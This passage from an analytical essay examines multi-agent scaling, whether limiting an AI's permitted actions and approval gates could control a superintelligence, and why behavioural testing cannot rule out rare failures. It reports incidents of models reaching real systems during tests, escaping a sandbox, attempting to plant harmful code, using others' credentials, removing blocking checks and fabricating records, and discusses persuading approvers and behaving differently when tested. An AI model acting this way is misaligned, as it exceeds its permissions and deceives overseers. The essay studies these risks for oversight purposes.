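independent ones. With no correlation, 30 agents count as 30. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as fewer than two.

The correlation can itself depend on the size of the team, and Bertalanič and Fortuna model it as *c* × *N*^(−β). The constant *c* sets how similar the agents are, and β sets how fast the similarity fades as the team grows. The efficiency of the team is then

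*N*_eff ÷ *N* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*(*N* − 1)*N*^(−β)).

If β is zero, the effective size cannot exceed 1/*c*, however many agents join. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team. It grows in proportion to the team only if β is 1 or more.

To estimate the two constants, they gave questions to teams of up to 30 agents. The agents first answered alone, then saw the other answers and revised their own twice. For teams built from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, β was near zero on all three sets of questions. The ceiling was about 1.2 effective agents on two multiple-choice tests and about 1.8 on a set of arithmetic word problems. On the word problems, 30 agents that did not see each other's answers were equivalent to about six effective agents, so discussion had removed most of the variety.

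Discussion itself contributed little to the accuracy gains. In two control conditions, the agents saw either only their own previous answer or answers to unrelated questions. On the word problems, they improved about as much in both conditions as they did with discussion, so the benefit came from looking at the question again. Mixing three families of models was the only change that raised accuracy above the ceiling, which suggests that different models make more varied mistakes than copies of one model do.

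This law applies more narrowly than λ does. Most of the models were small, the questions were short, and every agent worked on the same question. Two agents who proofread different halves of a book can agree about everything and still finish in half the time. Strong agreement is also harmless when the agents agree on the right answer. The law matters in tasks that depend on one agent noticing what all the others have missed. On such tasks, ten thousand copies of a model may have few more ideas than ten copies.

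### What experiments on teams have found

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed experiment on a trained team. A chief-executive agent receives a task, designs an organisation for it and hires up to eight specialists. All the agents have the same weights. They share a workspace and a message board, where each agent can follow a channel closely, skim it or mute it. Each can also read everything a colleague has done. The company General Reasoning trained the model on 147 kinds of task. It rewarded all the agents for the joint result and set a time limit to encourage them to work in parallel.

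On a test of advanced mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 23.8% as a single agent and 39.0% with eight specialists, an unusually large gain. On a finance test, the score rose from 38.1% to 42.5%. The organisation beat the single agent on 12 of 16 tests, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. It did not help on programming tests.

The comparison so far is unfair to the single agent, because nine agents produce much more text than one and models usually do better when they think for longer. Zarov and colleagues therefore let a single agent use as many tokens as the whole organisation did, and it recovered about four fifths of the organisation's average gain. Eight agents working separately, with a selector to choose among their answers, did about as well. The organisation's average gain was under four points, so the fifth that the single agent did not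 recover is roughly one point or less.

Based on calculated running times, however, the organisation reached similar scores in about a third of the time taken by the single agent with equal tokens, and in just over half the time taken by the eight separate agents. If nine agents are three times as fast as one, λ is 0.5, including the time agents spend waiting for each other. This is at the bottom of Ord's range, though that range comes from a different model and different tasks.

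The Claude Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic's report on testing that model, describes teams of one to 100 agents. According to Understanding AI's account, going from one agent to ten improved results the most, and adding more helped much less. In two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. One would expect this if extra agents mostly speed up the work.

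Other researchers who held computing power equal found even less benefit from teams. *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* (The Decoder) describes tests of four models on two sets of multi-step reasoning problems, with five ways of organising a team. The single agent nearly always came first or equal first. The Stanford researchers blame handoffs, because an agent summarising its work may leave out something that the next agent needs. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares 260 configurations that differed in the form of coordination and the strength of the model but had the same instructions, tools and computing power. As the title indicates, a team may stop being worthwhile once the individual model is good enough.

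Short reasoning problems don't suit teams of agents well, because there is little work to divide. The strongest evidence in favor of teams comes from long tasks. In September 2026, scientists from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, compared collaborating agents with individual agents that had plenty of time and resources. According to Understanding AI, the teams scored higher on some tests, and on one task only the team finished. Teams helped most when a task was long and the agents could check their progress.

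One task is weak evidence for a general claim, and an individual agent may fail because its memory is limited. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works alone for days has to discard or compress the record of its earlier work. A team can divide that record among its members. Better memory for single agents might remove this advantage.

#### Teams can learn to be teams

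All these figures depend on training. When Zarov's group put two other models into the Avalon organisation without that training, each scored worse than it did alone on 12 of 16 tests. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, has described the same difficulty in earlier reasoning models. They were trained to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for exchanging messages.

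The Avalon organisations changed during training. In software projects, the share of hires with a leading role rose from about 1% to 11%. The share of attempts in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. At first most plans gave each agent one component to build, but later plans more often separated building, testing and reviewing.

The growth of hierarchy is surprising because Tomašev and his co-authors expect AI collectives to need less of it, since a coordinator could deal with every agent directly. Nine agents form 36 pairs that might need to communicate, and 10,000 agents form about 50 million. If a small team already routes messages through leaders, a large one will probably need several layers of them, with the delays and lost information that such layers cause in human organisations. However, the finding comes from one mid-sized model, and a stronger one may be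 able to work with more agents at once.

A less controlled example from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, suggests that a large group of agents can produce something more easily than it can produce something coherent. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how Cursor's agents built a web browser from scratch over a long run. The browser worked as a proof of concept but was nowhere near finished software. Cursor later had a redesigned swarm rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation alone, which the earlier swarm had struggled to do.

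### The 10,000-agent proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem within a few days. The problem asks whether solutions to the equations that describe fluid flow always stay smooth in three dimensions or can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The group that produced the final proof had about 10,000 agents working at the same time.

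The solution is OpenAI's own claim, and independent mathematicians need to check the proof carefully before anyone can rely on it. Even a correct proof would not show how much the 10,000 agents contributed. OpenAI did not repeat the run with fewer agents because runs on that scale are expensive. Brown said that he had no evidence favoring 10,000 agents and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. He gave nearly all the credit to the unreleased model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

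Ord's range for λ gives a rough idea of how much the agents may have sped up the run. If the run took three days and λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, a group of 1,000 agents would have needed 9 to 15 days, and a single agent ten months to five years. The estimate is loose, since Ord's figures are for a different model and nobody knows whether one agent could stay productive for five years. But it does show that Brown's remark is compatible with a large effect on speed, because even if one agent could find a proof in principle, many agents may be needed to find it within a month.

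Brown has inside knowledge of the run, which gives his judgement weight, but he also works for the company that sells the model. Nobody has made the comparison, so his estimate is an opinion.

### Faster, or able to do new things

There is good evidence that teams of agents are faster. In results from different developers, models and tasks, the first few agents bring most of the benefit and further agents add less and less. The evidence for thousands of agents is much weaker, because it consists of one uncontrolled run and extrapolation from small teams.

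The evidence that teams can do what a single agent could never do is weak. It consists mainly of the Microsoft and Berkeley results and the small part of Avalon's gain that extra thinking did not recover. OpenAI claims more in its *Builders guide to GPT-5.6*, telling customers that several agents bring "higher intelligence" as well as speed on complex, divisible tasks. But a customer who compares a team with one agent at ordinary settings will see better answers from the team simply because it did more work. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam concludes from the available data that agents add much more speed than intelligence. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

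The benefit of adding agents depends largely on whether a single agent has any chance of success. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding the crucial idea, and somebody can recognise the idea when it appears, 500 independent attempts will succeed about 99% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, 10,000 attempts will succeed about 1% of the time. If the idea is beyond the model altogether, no number of copies will find it. Copies of a model are not independent, so 500 of them may amount to far fewer independent attempts. Because somebody has to recognise the right idea, teams should do best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, and worst where nobody can tell a good idea from a plausible one.

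Speed and ability are also harder to separate when there is a deadline. A cyberattack that takes one agent two years is hardly a threat, because the target will have replaced its software by then. The same attack is a serious threat if a thousand agents can carry it out in three weeks. For a defender, the group has gained a new ability, even if each agent could eventually have found every step. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence also includes a time limit.

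On this evidence, a large population of weak agents doesn't look like a superintelligence, but a much larger population of agents that each outperform the best human experts could. Some researchers expect such a population soon. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that automated AI research could soon lead to billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything and think much faster. He and Naam disagree less about groups than it seems, because Naam's doubts concern copies of today's models, whereas Christiano expects the models themselves to improve a great deal.

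### How the two trajectories differ

By Ord's figures, every tenfold increase in agents running a fixed model multiplies speed by between 3.2 and 5, so each equal gain in speed requires more additional agents than the last. A self-improving system might follow a different curve, because in a software explosion each gain makes the next one come sooner. The population's capability grows as fast as its owners can supply chips, energy and better ways of organising it, and does not accelerate by itself.

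The capability of a population of agents can grow abruptly. Training a stronger model takes months, but an owner who already has the chips can move 10,000 instances onto one task in an afternoon. A better orchestrator can spread through a network as quickly as any other software update. The population's capability will therefore probably grow in sudden jumps, separated by periods of little change. A single improving system would be more likely to advance in proportion to its research, with a new model at the end of each round.

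The two curves combine when the agents' task is AI research, because every agent in the population can switch to the better model that results. If the 20 million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate replaced 2,000 people, there would be 10,000 times as many researchers, and research would go 100 times as fast if λ is 0.5 and about 630 times as fast if λ is 0.7. That assumes the AI researchers are as good as the people they replaced and never have to wait for an experiment. Brown does not expect a speed-up anywhere near a hundredfold in the near future, but he does not rule out a threefold one.

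Trammell describes three ways this loop could develop. If the means of working in parallel improve at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual models hold and an explosion remains possible. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology in general, the explosion happens later and more gradually. If they only keep pace with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once but not keep accelerating it. Nobody yet knows which case applies. To investigate, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording when new members start to repeat each other's work.

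Testing a small team of agents before deployment may not show a developer what a larger team can do. James Tillman, writing for Forethought (2026), distinguishes systems that stop improving at the amount of computation per task they had in training from systems that keep improving well beyond it. If a model trained in groups of ten gains nothing from larger groups, a test with ten agents shows most of what it can do. If it keeps improving in groups of up to 10,000, the same test can miss a dangerous ability, and full-scale tests may cost too much to run often. Tillman thinks developers have begun to build systems that keep improving in this way only within the past year, and perhaps only in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where an agent can easily tell whether it is making progress.

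## Why permitted actions may matter more than architecture

Developers may not be able to find out everything a powerful system can do before they deploy it, but they can still decide what it is allowed to do. An AI affects the world only through actions, such as sending a message, running a program, moving money or steering a machine. If it cannot take the action that would cause a particular harm, it cannot cause that harm, whatever its goals or design. Suppose a bank requires two employees to approve every transfer above a million dollars. The rule stops a careless clerk, a thief with a stolen password and an AI agent that has misread its instructions, and the bank does not need to know which of them made the request.

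If this argument holds for superintelligence, people could control a superintelligent system without understanding its architecture, meaning its network design, training and form of reasoning. They would need to know its action surface, the set of actions it can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. Developers often change their training methods and keep the details secret, but a bank decides what its own payment system accepts. Its rules also work the same way for one dominant system and for ten thousand agents with different owners.

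### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents the best-known version of the argument. It distinguishes an AI's capability from its power, or ability to change its surroundings. A chess program has superhuman capability but no power beyond the board. On this view, policy should keep growing capability from turning into power. One way is least privilege, an old computer security rule that gives each program only the permissions its job requires.

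Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains why they expect this to work. AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, and many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. An AI cannot remove those limits by improving its own design, just as a brilliant medical student cannot get a licence to operate by studying harder. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals (alignment). They think this is not particularly hard and requires no scientific breakthrough.

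However, they also hold that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Their confidence therefore applies to AI systems that do not far exceed people at most tasks, and can't simply carry over to systems that do. A 2026 critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls it "deeply wrong" to treat AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but does not accept that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

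A more modest reason to concentrate on permissions is that people know more about them than about an AI's inner tendencies. A company can list its agent's permissions today, but it has no comparable list of the agent's goals. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", mainly because the experiments were too artificial to support firm conclusions about real use. They also describe earlier work by Stix and co-authors, who analysed permissions and deployment settings because so little was known about inner tendencies.

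The same AI can also produce different outcomes in different deployments. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An inspector who had examined only the model would have had little reason to expect such different results. The losses were trivial because the agent controlled a vending machine rather than something like a pension fund.

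Gardhouse and her co-authors use the case to criticise the European Union's AI Act, which is based on the assumption that an AI system has clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk once it is in use. They argue that rules designed for the model as a finished product will miss risks that arise when agents act in real settings.

### Intelligence, knowledge and action surface

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, grants what Narayanan and Kapoor deny. He supposes that a superintelligent agent exists and examines what else it would need to cause a catastrophe. His model has three factors:

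- *Intelligence* is skill at choosing which hypotheses to test. One system is more intelligent than another if, with the same knowledge and the same computing budget, more of the ideas it ranks highly turn out to be correct.
- *Knowledge* is the set of relevant facts the system can reach without running new experiments or breaking into anything.
- *Action surface* is what the system can do. Luuk calls this factor "control", but it is the AI's control over the world and not people's control over the AI.

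Separating intelligence from knowledge matters because people often credit one with the achievements of the other. Luuk's example is Archimedes, who was probably as gifted as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity. He had no algebraic notation, no long record of planetary observations and no results from nineteenth-century experiments with light. Conversely, rulers of ordinary ability have caused enormous harm because they inherited a large action surface in the form of an army, a treasury and a police force.

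Luuk scores each factor from 0 to 1 and combines them into a measure of real-world impact:

impact = (*I* × *K* × *C*) + (*K* × *C*) + *C*

Here *I* is intelligence, *K* is knowledge and *C* is the action surface. The first term covers new discoveries that the system makes and applies. The second covers known procedures that a system can follow without much intelligence. The third covers brute authority, such as access to a button that shuts down a power station.

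A superintelligent system with half the relevant knowledge and a small action surface might have *I* = 1, *K* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.2. Its impact would then be 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. Halving its intelligence would lower the total only to 0.35, while halving its action surface would lower it to 0.2.

This result comes more from the formula's structure than from anything about AI. Impact is always proportional to the action surface because *C* appears in every term, while intelligence appears in only one. Even with complete knowledge, going from no intelligence to superintelligence raises impact by just half, from 2*C* to 3*C*. Few people would accept that as a description of the world. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, not a calibrated law. It is useful for distinguishing the routes to harm, but it can't be evidence that the action surface matters most.

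### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

Luuk next breaks the idea of a fast catastrophe into six conditions, where "fast" means within minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent agent exists.
2. The agent either already has the knowledge that a catastrophe requires or lacks it.
3. If it lacks that knowledge, it acquires it quickly.
4. It quickly turns its knowledge into an action surface large enough for a catastrophe.
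5. The knowledge and the action surface together make it able to cause the catastrophe reliably.
6. It quickly uses that ability for a catastrophic end.

The second condition determines whether the third applies, because an agent that already knows enough can go straight to the fourth. This would be the case if dangerous machinery already exists and only a narrow authorisation step protects it. An agent attacking computer networks might need new knowledge but could gather it within hours. One that has to invent a new physical technology would need experiments, and Luuk expects the fast route to fail in that case.

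He bases that expectation on how long it takes to test ideas in the real world. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. A chemist with a brilliant idea for a drug still needs days or weeks to make the compound, weeks or months to test it for toxicity, and years for clinical trials. Running many experiments in parallel helps less than it seems when each depends on the result of the one before.

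Bostrom thought that a superintelligence might infer a great deal from little evidence and so need fewer experiments. Luuk replies that even a correct theory gives its author no physical power until somebody uses it to build something. If an agent could learn everything by reasoning, everything would depend on the fourth condition, and restrictions on the actions available to the agent would matter even more.

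Luuk assumes that the AI meets the sixth condition, which concerns its goals, because he is asking whether people could survive a hostile superintelligence. His answer depends on preventing the AI from meeting the third and fourth conditions. But the six conditions are not independent. An agent that meets the first by a wide margin is more likely to meet the third and fourth, because it will be better at finding knowledge and obtaining access. Multiplying modest probabilities for each condition therefore does not give a valid estimate of the risk.

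The conditions also do not cover accidents and slow catastrophes. In a passive loss of control, for example, the AI has permission for every step and never has to satisfy the fourth condition quickly.

### How much faster a cleverer agent would be

An agent with a given action surface still benefits from intelligence because it wastes less time on bad ideas. Luuk puts a number on this advantage. In his model an agent faces a list of hypotheses, of which a share *q* are useful. With probability β it picks the best useful one, and otherwise it picks at random. A random pick is useful with probability *q*, so the chance that its next test succeeds is

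β + (1 − β)*q*.

A more intelligent agent with β₁ therefore reaches its next success faster than a less intelligent one with β₂ by a factor of

*M* = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)*q*] ÷ [β₂ + (1 − β₂)*q*].

Luuk uses 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and 0.1 for a regular one. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, the superintelligent agent succeeds on 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91% of its tests. The regular agent succeeds on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. The speed-up is the ratio of these rates, about 4.8.

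| Share of useful hypotheses (*q*) | Tests per success, β = 0.9 | Tests per success, β = 0.1 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 times |
| 1 in 10 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 4.8 times |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 times |

The speed-up grows as useful ideas become rarer, but it cannot exceed β₁ ÷ β₂, which is 9 here. Nearly all the growth comes from the regular agent getting slower, since the superintelligent agent needs about 1.1 tests per success in every row. Even a perfect agent needs one test per success, so if a project requires ten discoveries in sequence and each test takes a month, no agent in this model can finish in less than ten months.

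Luuk concludes that believers in a fast takeoff face a dilemma. Intelligence gives little advantage if useful ideas are common. If they are rare, the advantage is large but does not imply fast progress in physical science, where each test is slow.

The floor of one test per discovery is much more robust than the ceiling of 9. β is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, and no agent can be more than ten times as fast as one with a β of 0.1. But Luuk chose 0.1, and nobody has measured β for a person, a research group or an AI. If the regular agent's β were 0.001, the ceiling would be 900.

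The model also leaves out much of what people mean by intelligence. Its agent can't think of a hypothesis that is missing from the list, design one experiment that settles twenty questions, or invent an instrument that makes later tests faster. Luuk acknowledges this last omission and says that better instruments could greatly speed up testing, but he adds that someone would first have to build and validate them, which also takes time.

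### What gates do in the simulation

Luuk used a simulation to test the effect of authorisation gates, which block an action until a person or institution approves it. The agents search through 100 real hypotheses and, in the harder settings, 900 useless ones. They can test some hypotheses only after confirming others, just as a chemist must make a compound before measuring its effects. Luuk ran each setting 100 times and recorded how long the agents took to make every discovery open to them.

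A digital test takes one unit of time and a physical test takes 100. The versions with gates require approval for ten hypotheses that many others depend on. Testing one of these ten takes 20 units in the digital setting and 500 in the physical one.

| Setting | Regular agent (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (β = 0.9) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no gates | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, ten gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
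| Physical, no gates | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, ten gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

In the digital setting, gates cut the superintelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The agent does the quick tests first and leaves the slow, gated ones for last, but then has to wait for approval as any other agent would. Luuk infers that gates hold back superintelligent agents disproportionately because such agents waste little time to begin with.

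That is true of the ratio, but it could mislead someone defending against the agent. If a digital test takes a day, the gates delay the superintelligent agent by 41 days and the regular agent by 56. The superintelligent agent's delay is proportionally larger only because it would take just 10.5 days without gates. Even with gates, it finishes well before a regular agent without them. The defender gains 41 days, which help only if someone uses them to notice what is happening and respond.

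The same figures also complicate Luuk's claim that limiting the action surface works better than limiting intelligence. Reducing β from 0.9 to 0.1 in the digital setting without gates delays the agent by about 80 days, roughly twice the delay from the ten gates. Luuk accepts that lower intelligence causes substantial delays in every setting. He prefers gates for reasons outside the simulation: a less intelligent system is less useful, another developer may build the more intelligent one anyway, and no operator could reduce a running system's intelligence faster than it improves itself. The last reason does not count against deciding in advance not to build such a system.

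The most important assumption in the simulation is that an agent at a gate can only wait or do something else first. It cannot forge an approval, find a way round the gate or persuade the approver. Given this assumption, it follows almost automatically that the delay will reduce the advantage of more intelligent agents, because intelligence cannot shorten it. Luuk describes the simulation as a stress test of his framework, not as a model of real AI systems, and he calls for experiments with real agents.

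### What agents did with open access in 2026

No such experiments have been published, but two sets of incidents show what current agents can do when they have more actions available than their task requires.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them. In the most serious one, a model obtained several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, software that a model had released ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

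The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic discovered them only in July, when it checked its records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on the company Hugging Face. For about three months, the people in charge were wrong about what their own systems could do. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the incidents either.

Luuk's definition of the action surface includes only actions that an AI both may and can carry out, so it leaves out actions that are forbidden but possible. Anthropic's models were not supposed to reach the internet, but they could, and the harm came from actions that this definition excludes. A list of permissions protects people only if someone checks that the AI cannot carry out the forbidden actions.

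The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with seven models. AISI had also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to add harmful code to a public software project, which a human reviewer rejected. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents had been active for up to three days before a general security alert revealed them, and staff then contained them within about an hour.

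AISI's agents did not break out of their test environment, because they did not need to. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and lack of filters. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a second testing organisation reported further cases on the same day as AISI.

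These incidents support the argument from permitted actions in one respect. The models reached real targets through access that people had left open or granted. Closing that access would have prevented the harm, whatever was happening inside the models. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. Anthropic also tightened its security, and the OECD's incident record *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists a temporary halt in training among the consequences.

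But the incidents also show that the model matters. AISI's seven models had the same kind of access and used it very differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rows of the table differ, which suggests that the action surface alone did not determine the outcome. The numbers are small, and errors in the instructions made the task look impossible in some runs, so the table is not a fair ranking of the models. Anthropic saw similar variation. One of its older models continued after identifying its target as real, while its newest stopped. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison, and the company has an interest in reporting that its models are improving.

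An AI's access limits the harm it can do, and its training affects how close it comes to that limit. People can rely on restricting access alone only if they can set the limit low enough that the worst behaviour would be tolerable. This is feasible for a vending machine but much harder for a system that needs broad access to be useful, which presumably includes any superintelligence that people would pay to run.

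### Whether the limits would hold against a superintelligence

#### Widening its own permissions

An AI could use the actions it is permitted to gain access to others that it wasn't given. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they exploited a previously unknown software flaw to leave a closed test environment. Some writers argue that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to full access, and that a superintelligence would find it.

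Luuk accepts that limits on a superintelligent AI's permitted actions would be futile if it could always find a flaw to get around them, leaving alignment as the only protection. But he argues that the AI would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw, and would have to act before anyone responded. Whether it could do all this depends on the system. For example, an AI connected only to a printer could not exploit a flaw in a web server.

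The reply works best for gates that do not depend on software. If a machine starts only when two people turn physical keys, no program can turn them, however intelligent. But most gates today are software, and the escape in July shows that existing agents can find flaws their owners have missed. An engineer can test a gate against known attacks but not against attacks that only a superintelligence would think of. This suggests that a smaller action surface gives an AI fewer places to start an attack, but nobody knows how small it would have to be to be safe.

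#### Persuading the people at the gate

A person who must approve an AI's actions can be persuaded to approve a harmful one. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, an approver may not recognize that a request is against their interests, because someone who approves a harmful change usually believes it is routine.

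Luuk relies instead on arrangements in which persuading one person achieves little. An organisation can divide authority among several people, confirm requests through a separate channel and limit what anyone can delegate. An AI with a 10% chance of persuading any one approver has a 1% chance of persuading two who decide independently, but its chance may be close to 10% if the same argument tends to convince both. Repetition also helps the AI. A 1% chance per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, so an approval process needs a limit on attempts as well as a second approver.

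In the AISI incident, a reviewer refused the agent's code. This is encouraging, but AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. No technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

Luuk also recommends that AI systems only give advice unless someone has explicitly approved them to act. This helps if people examine the advice. If they routinely follow it without examining it, the AI can in effect do whatever those people can do, even though it has no permission to act itself.

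#### Acting where tests are fast

Luuk regards purely digital domains as the main exception to his argument. An agent that looks for software flaws or trades in financial markets can test thousands of ideas in the time a biologist needs to test one, so the slowness of the physical world offers little protection. He concedes that gates and limits on knowledge cannot stop an agent that gets past them before anyone responds and then acts immediately. An agent can move money out of an account or change the settings on a company's cloud servers within seconds.

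Luuk proposes putting "physics in the loop" by adding deliberate delays, hardware keys and human approval to the digital actions that matter most. Such delays occur naturally in the physical world, but in the digital world someone has to build them, pay for them and defend them against colleagues who want the work done faster. Luuk expects commercial pressure to give AI systems a wider range of actions and to remove gates that slow things down.

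AI research is largely digital, so the exception covers the work that could produce a superintelligence. A developer could require several people to approve each large training run and have the hardware enforce their decision. But the developer would be more tempted to drop this requirement as research sped up, just as it would with a mandatory review of each new model.

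## What observed behaviour can and cannot prove

Limits on permissions cannot settle every question of control, because a useful AI needs some freedom to act and its overseers must decide how much. They could base that decision on its record, as an employer does with a new hire. They would watch the AI in many situations, count its mistakes, and give it more freedom as its record improves. On this view, they would not need to know how it works inside.

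An AI's record of past behaviour protects less than a limit on its permissions, because overseers have to use the record to predict how the AI will act in situations they have not yet seen. The value of that prediction depends mainly on how rare failures have to be and whether the AI can tell when people are testing it.

### The case for judging conduct

An AI does damage through its actions, so a hidden goal that never influences them is harmless, and a system with excellent goals can still delete a hospital's records by mistake. Behaviour also allows comparisons between very different systems. A regulator could give the same tasks to a single model, a team of agents and any future type of system without asking developers for trade secrets.

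Judging the design is harder, because developers choose how a neural network learns but not what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour. It describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow.

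Behavioural evidence can also support successful predictions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a way to estimate how often a new model will misbehave in real use by simulating that use before release. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave a better estimate than the previous model's record in 8 of 11 comparisons, and a better estimate than deliberately difficult prompts in all four comparisons. These are small samples, and the method can only estimate misbehaviour that is common enough to appear in the simulation.

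In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) regard behavioural testing as often adequate for measuring demographic bias, narrow limits on capability, and robustness to specified disturbances. Their objection to it concerns rarer and more serious dangers.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose that an AI fails on a share *p* of its tasks. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record, statisticians usually look for the *p* at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

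(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, overseers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show at the same confidence that it is below one in a billion, they need about three billion trials without a failure.

A one-in-a-billion standard may sound excessive, but a large fleet performs a great many tasks. If each of the 20 million AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate completed one task a day, a perfect test record would still be compatible with the following numbers of failures:

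| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a fleet doing 20 million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 200,000 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 20 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every 50 days |

Most failures would be harmless mistakes. But if even one could cause a catastrophe, only the last row is close to acceptable, and it may not be close enough. If each trial takes ten minutes and 10,000 run at once, three billion trials take nearly six years, and the developer will have replaced the model long before then.

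The formula also holds only if the trials resemble real use, the trials are independent, and somebody recognises each failure. A thousand slightly reworded versions of one task provide far less evidence than a thousand independent trials. Failures would be especially hard to recognise in a superintelligence's work, and testers would record flawed work as a success if no human could find the flaw.

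Testers can do better than random sampling by searching for failures. OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to look for situations where its models misbehave. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. A search like this can find a one-in-a-billion failure without a billion trials. But if it finds nothing, overseers still cannot estimate the failure rate, because nobody knows how likely the auditors were to find a failure that existed.

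### Identical in every test

More trials of the same kind may not help if an AI behaves differently outside them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal version of this problem. His theorem makes three assumptions:

- Evaluators observe the AI in only a finite set of situations.
- The AI's behaviour can depend on some clue that is correlated with being in a test.
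- At least two possible AIs would behave identically in all the tested situations and differently in some others.

So no test confined to those situations can tell the two AIs apart. The evaluators' data depend only on what they put in and how the AI responds. Both are the same for the two AIs, so any given transcript is as likely from one as from the other. Repeating the tests only produces more transcripts that fit both. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

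Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half of the bridges have them in real use. An agent passes every test whether it always avoids lava, relies on the guardrails to find its way, or takes a dangerous short cut whenever they are missing.

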